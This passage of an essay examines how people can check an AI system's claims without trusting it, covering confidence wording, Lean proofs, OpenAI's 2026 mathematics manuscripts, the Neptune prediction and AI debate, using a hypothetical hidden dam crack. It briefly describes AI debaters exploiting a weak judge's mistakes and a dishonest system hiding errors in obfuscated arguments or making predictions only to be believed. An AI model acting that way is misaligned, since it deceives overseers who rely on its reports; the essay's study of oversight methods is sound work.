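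Matching the machine's language to its confidence may work better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the wording expressed doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, people's estimates became more accurate. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, and the method depends on those probabilities being accurate. For the hidden crack, the company could match the system's wording to its internal probability and still not know whether to believe that probability.

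## Proofs, predictions and debates that people can check

The company can sometimes avoid having to trust the system by asking it for something that people can check for themselves.

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 1,022,117. A person who tries dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will need 169 attempts to find one that works. But if a machine answers "1,009 and 1,013", the person can confirm it with a single multiplication, whether or not the machine is honest and however it found the numbers. The difference between finding and checking is far larger for well-chosen numbers of 600 digits. A phone can multiply the factors in an instant, but nobody has published a method that would let today's computers find them.

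Many other problems are hard to solve but easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a formula made of logical conditions. Finding values that satisfy all the conditions may take a very long search, but a machine can prove that such values exist by producing them. If no values work, there is no known method that always gives a proof this short.

Claims about the dam have a similar asymmetry. If the system had reported a crack at a particular spot, the company could confirm it with one drill hole. But its report that there is no crack is harder to check, because there is no single place to drill. If there were a crack and each randomly placed hole had a 2 percent chance of hitting it, fifty holes would still miss it 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

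Mathematicians can often check a counterexample quickly. In July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial formulas can be reversed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation can verify it. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, presented this way, it looks like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own explanation of it as an exercise. So people could be sure the conjecture was false before they understood why the counterexample worked.

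### What a proof assistant certifies

Most theorems need a longer argument, and a human referee can overlook a false step. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) explains that Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions and earlier results. Take the theorem that the square of an even number is even:

1. By definition, a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.

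2. Suppose that n is even, so n = 2k.

3. Then n² = (2k)² = 4k² = 2(2k²).

4. Since 2k² is a whole number, n² is even.

A mathematician might write only the third line. A Lean proof must also identify the law of arithmetic behind each change in that line, and each law needs its own proof from the axioms. Lean's library, mathlib, already contains many of these proofs. A person or a language model can write the new proof, with help from programs that fill in routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof. If the language model makes a bad inference, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer. They also have to make sure that the proof adds no new axioms and does not use Lean's "sorry" command, which stands in for a missing step.

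A proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the dam's software never opens the gates while anyone is in the channel below. They write this in Lean as "the software never opens the gates while the channel sensor reads 'occupied'". Even if the proof is correct, the gates could open on a swimmer if the sensor breaks.

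*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real mismatch between a theorem and its Lean version in a project on statistical learning. The theorem was about random quantities like a player's winnings in successive rounds of a fair game, where the expected winnings in each round are zero, given everything known beforehand. But an early version of the Lean definition treated the winnings themselves as known beforehand. If winnings are known in advance and their expected value is zero, they must be zero, so the Lean theorem covered only games in which nobody won or lost anything.

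People can check for such mismatches by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. In a project on Brownian motion, a tool narrowed the 227 items linked to the main theorem to 14 that a reviewer needed to read. Language models can help, but not yet reliably. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements and asked whether each matched the mathematics it was supposed to express. The best model was right 82.7 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 55.8 percent. Another AI model produced the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the cases where that model's answer was uncertain.

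### Certainty without understanding

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer checked in more than 1,000 hours. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that accepting this as a proof meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, which means following it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey this one, so mathematicians' belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know their results.

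Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and so had always assumed that whoever did them was reliable. These replies seem right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was also right that people's justification for believing the theorem includes facts about a machine. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. People no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs, only a small general checker, but the formal proof did not give them a simple reason why four colours are enough.

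### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them might have flaws.

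OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company also revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

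One of the best-supported results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8, which would be a great advance. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI repeated the Lean check successfully. They add that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the manuscript's claim. This is strong evidence for the theorem, even before mathematicians have absorbed the 199-page paper.

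Other results are less secure. A 62-page proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those two when Leech and colleagues wrote. Another manuscript is about two-dimensional shapes built from triangles, but its Lean version omits the requirement that the shapes be two-dimensional. Qiu and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledges this in its documentation.

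Errors in a written proof do not always ruin its conclusion. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived. The paper also reports that ordinary AI reviews can miss serious errors. In a different AI-assisted manuscript, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it.

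A written proof can also be wrong when its Lean version is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the proof, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, so Lean had verified the claim but not the proof they had given ChatGPT.

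Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In the written proof, one estimate requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result requires five and reaches its conclusion differently. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved.

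Mathematicians also want to know why the results are true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The formal proofs may not help much. Useful intermediate claims can show a reader how a proof works, but many of those in OpenAI's proofs were unnecessary. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib and found that 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, against 13 percent of mathlib's.

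People also need access to a proof to check it. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the proof is public, outside mathematicians can only rely on what OpenAI and the committee say about it.

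### A prediction about where to look

No proof from the axioms of mathematics can show that a real dam is sound, because the axioms contain no information about that dam. But a machine can predict something people can observe, even if they could not have worked out the prediction themselves.

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a star chart and found Neptune within a degree of that position. They could check Le Verrier's prediction without repeating his calculation. The major planets all appear close to one line across the sky, and a random guess along that line would come within a degree only about once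 in 180 tries, so the match was strong evidence that the prediction was not a lucky guess.

But it did not show that all his reasoning was right. Le Verrier had put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is about 30. The American astronomer Benjamin Peirce, father of Charles, called the discovery a happy accident. That seems too harsh, since the calculation pointed to roughly the right part of the sky, but the discovery does show that a partly mistaken model can produce a successful prediction.

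Newton's theory of gravity was not quite right either. In 1859 Le Verrier used similar reasoning to propose another unknown planet, later called Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. The discovery of Neptune was good evidence for Newton's theory, but it could not rule out a better theory that would also have predicted the planet.

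At the dam, the system could predict how far the wall will tilt if the company raises the reservoir by a metre. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance of a crack. From other dams, its engineers estimate that a tilt of less than 3 millimetres has a probability of 0.95 if the wall is sound and 0.1 if it is cracked. If the tilt turns out to be 2.8 millimetres, the company's credence in the crack should fall to

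(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 10 percent.

But if a small hidden crack would hardly affect the tilt, so that the second probability is 0.9 instead of 0.1, the same reading should lower the company's credence only to about 49 percent. The system's prediction would have been right, but the company would have learned little from it. A system whose only goal was to be believed could make many such predictions, all of which would come true whether or not the dam was cracked. The engineers should therefore look for a measurement that a crack would noticeably change, and another AI system might help them find one.

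### Two machines and a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which has won. In training, the winner receives the reward. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one system argues that the dam is cracked and points to an echo at the north end. The other replies that the echo comes from an old seam. The first answers that, according to page 212 of the building records, the seam is two metres higher than the source of the echo. The engineers can check page 212, even though they could not have analysed all the sensor data themselves.

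Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let x be a question with two possible answers, yes and no, and let the debaters take turns making statements c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. The judge can do only a quick check, V, of the finished debate. The debater who argues for "yes" can always win if

there is a c₁ such that for every c₂ there is a c₃ such that ... V(x, c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ) = yes.

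This is like having a winning strategy in a board game. A game with 40 moves and two options at each can be played in about 1.1 trillion ways, but if both players play perfectly, the judge has to watch only one game to learn who could force a win.

Here a check is "quick" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge limited to quick checks and working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one machine can give the judge a solution to check, such as the factors of a number, the judge can confirm the positive answers to questions in the class NP. If the judge instead hears a debate, whose length is limited in the same way as the running time, the judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE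 is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge's final check is always right. A person judging an argument about concrete has no such check, so it takes experiments to find out whether debate works with real judges.

### Experiments with debate

Debate can be compared with two baselines. In one, judges get no help. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. In one of these experiments, human judges made many errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

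Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest recent studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 human participants. It covered little-known scientific and technological subjects. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When judges had a consultant instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

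This result is encouraging but modest, because random guessing would give 50 percent. The judges in the debate group also started about ten points lower than those in the consultancy group, which may explain some of the difference between their gains. Combining several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers weighted the votes by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

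Debate did not consistently help AI judges. When the judges were given no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A company that used a weak AI judge to save its engineers' time might therefore get worse answers than it would without a debate.

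Carro and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed too. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. When they had no such advantage, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering the question directly. The dam example is closer to the first case, because the systems can search through more sensor data than the engineers could ever read.

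It is unclear how well debate would work with much more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### When the more persuasive side wins

The main objection to debate is that the judge may reward persuasiveness instead of truth. In the persuasion experiments, listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose such claims, but the judge must still decide which debater to believe.

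Carro and colleagues found some evidence for the objection when they had AI judges discuss a debate. Their instructions gave some judges a true belief about the subject and others a false one. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up the true belief 25.8 percent of the time and the false belief 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up the true belief less often than the false one, at 18.7 and 25.8 percent. The experiment tested how judges influence each other, not the debaters, but it suggests that the company should not use copies of one system as its jury.

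Training the debaters may make the problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which training with debate led to less of this kind of cheating than a more standard method did. The results are mixed, so we can't assume that debate will reward honesty.

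A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake where even an honest opponent cannot find it. Suppose it gives a 100-step argument that the dam is sound, and each step has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is about 37 percent. The opponent may be confident that the argument fails somewhere but unable to tell the judge where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed more complicated forms of debate to deal with it.

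Cooperation may suit some disagreements better than competition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and reports that it improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 percent. This might help if both systems are trying to find the answer, but if one is trying to hide the crack, the company would still need the other to challenge it.

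### Which claims people can check

At the dam, a formal proof could show that the gate software meets its specification, or that a wall of a certain shape and strength would bear a certain load, but not that the actual concrete has that strength. A prediction can test claims about the concrete if a crack would affect some measurement while there is still time to act. Debate can help if the disagreement depends on something the engineers can calculate, look up or drill for. With either prediction or debate, it is easier to confirm a crack at a named spot than to confirm that there are no cracks anywhere, though each well-chosen test that finds none makes the system's denial more credible.

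None of these methods could settle whether there was a crack in the dam that its owners ground into gravel in 1950. They would also be little help if the system predicted, through reasoning that no engineer could follow, that an unfamiliar process would destroy a dam in fifty years with no earlier signs. The company could wait to see whether the prediction came true, but by then it would be too late to save the dam. To decide now, it would have to rely on the system's record with claims that people could check.
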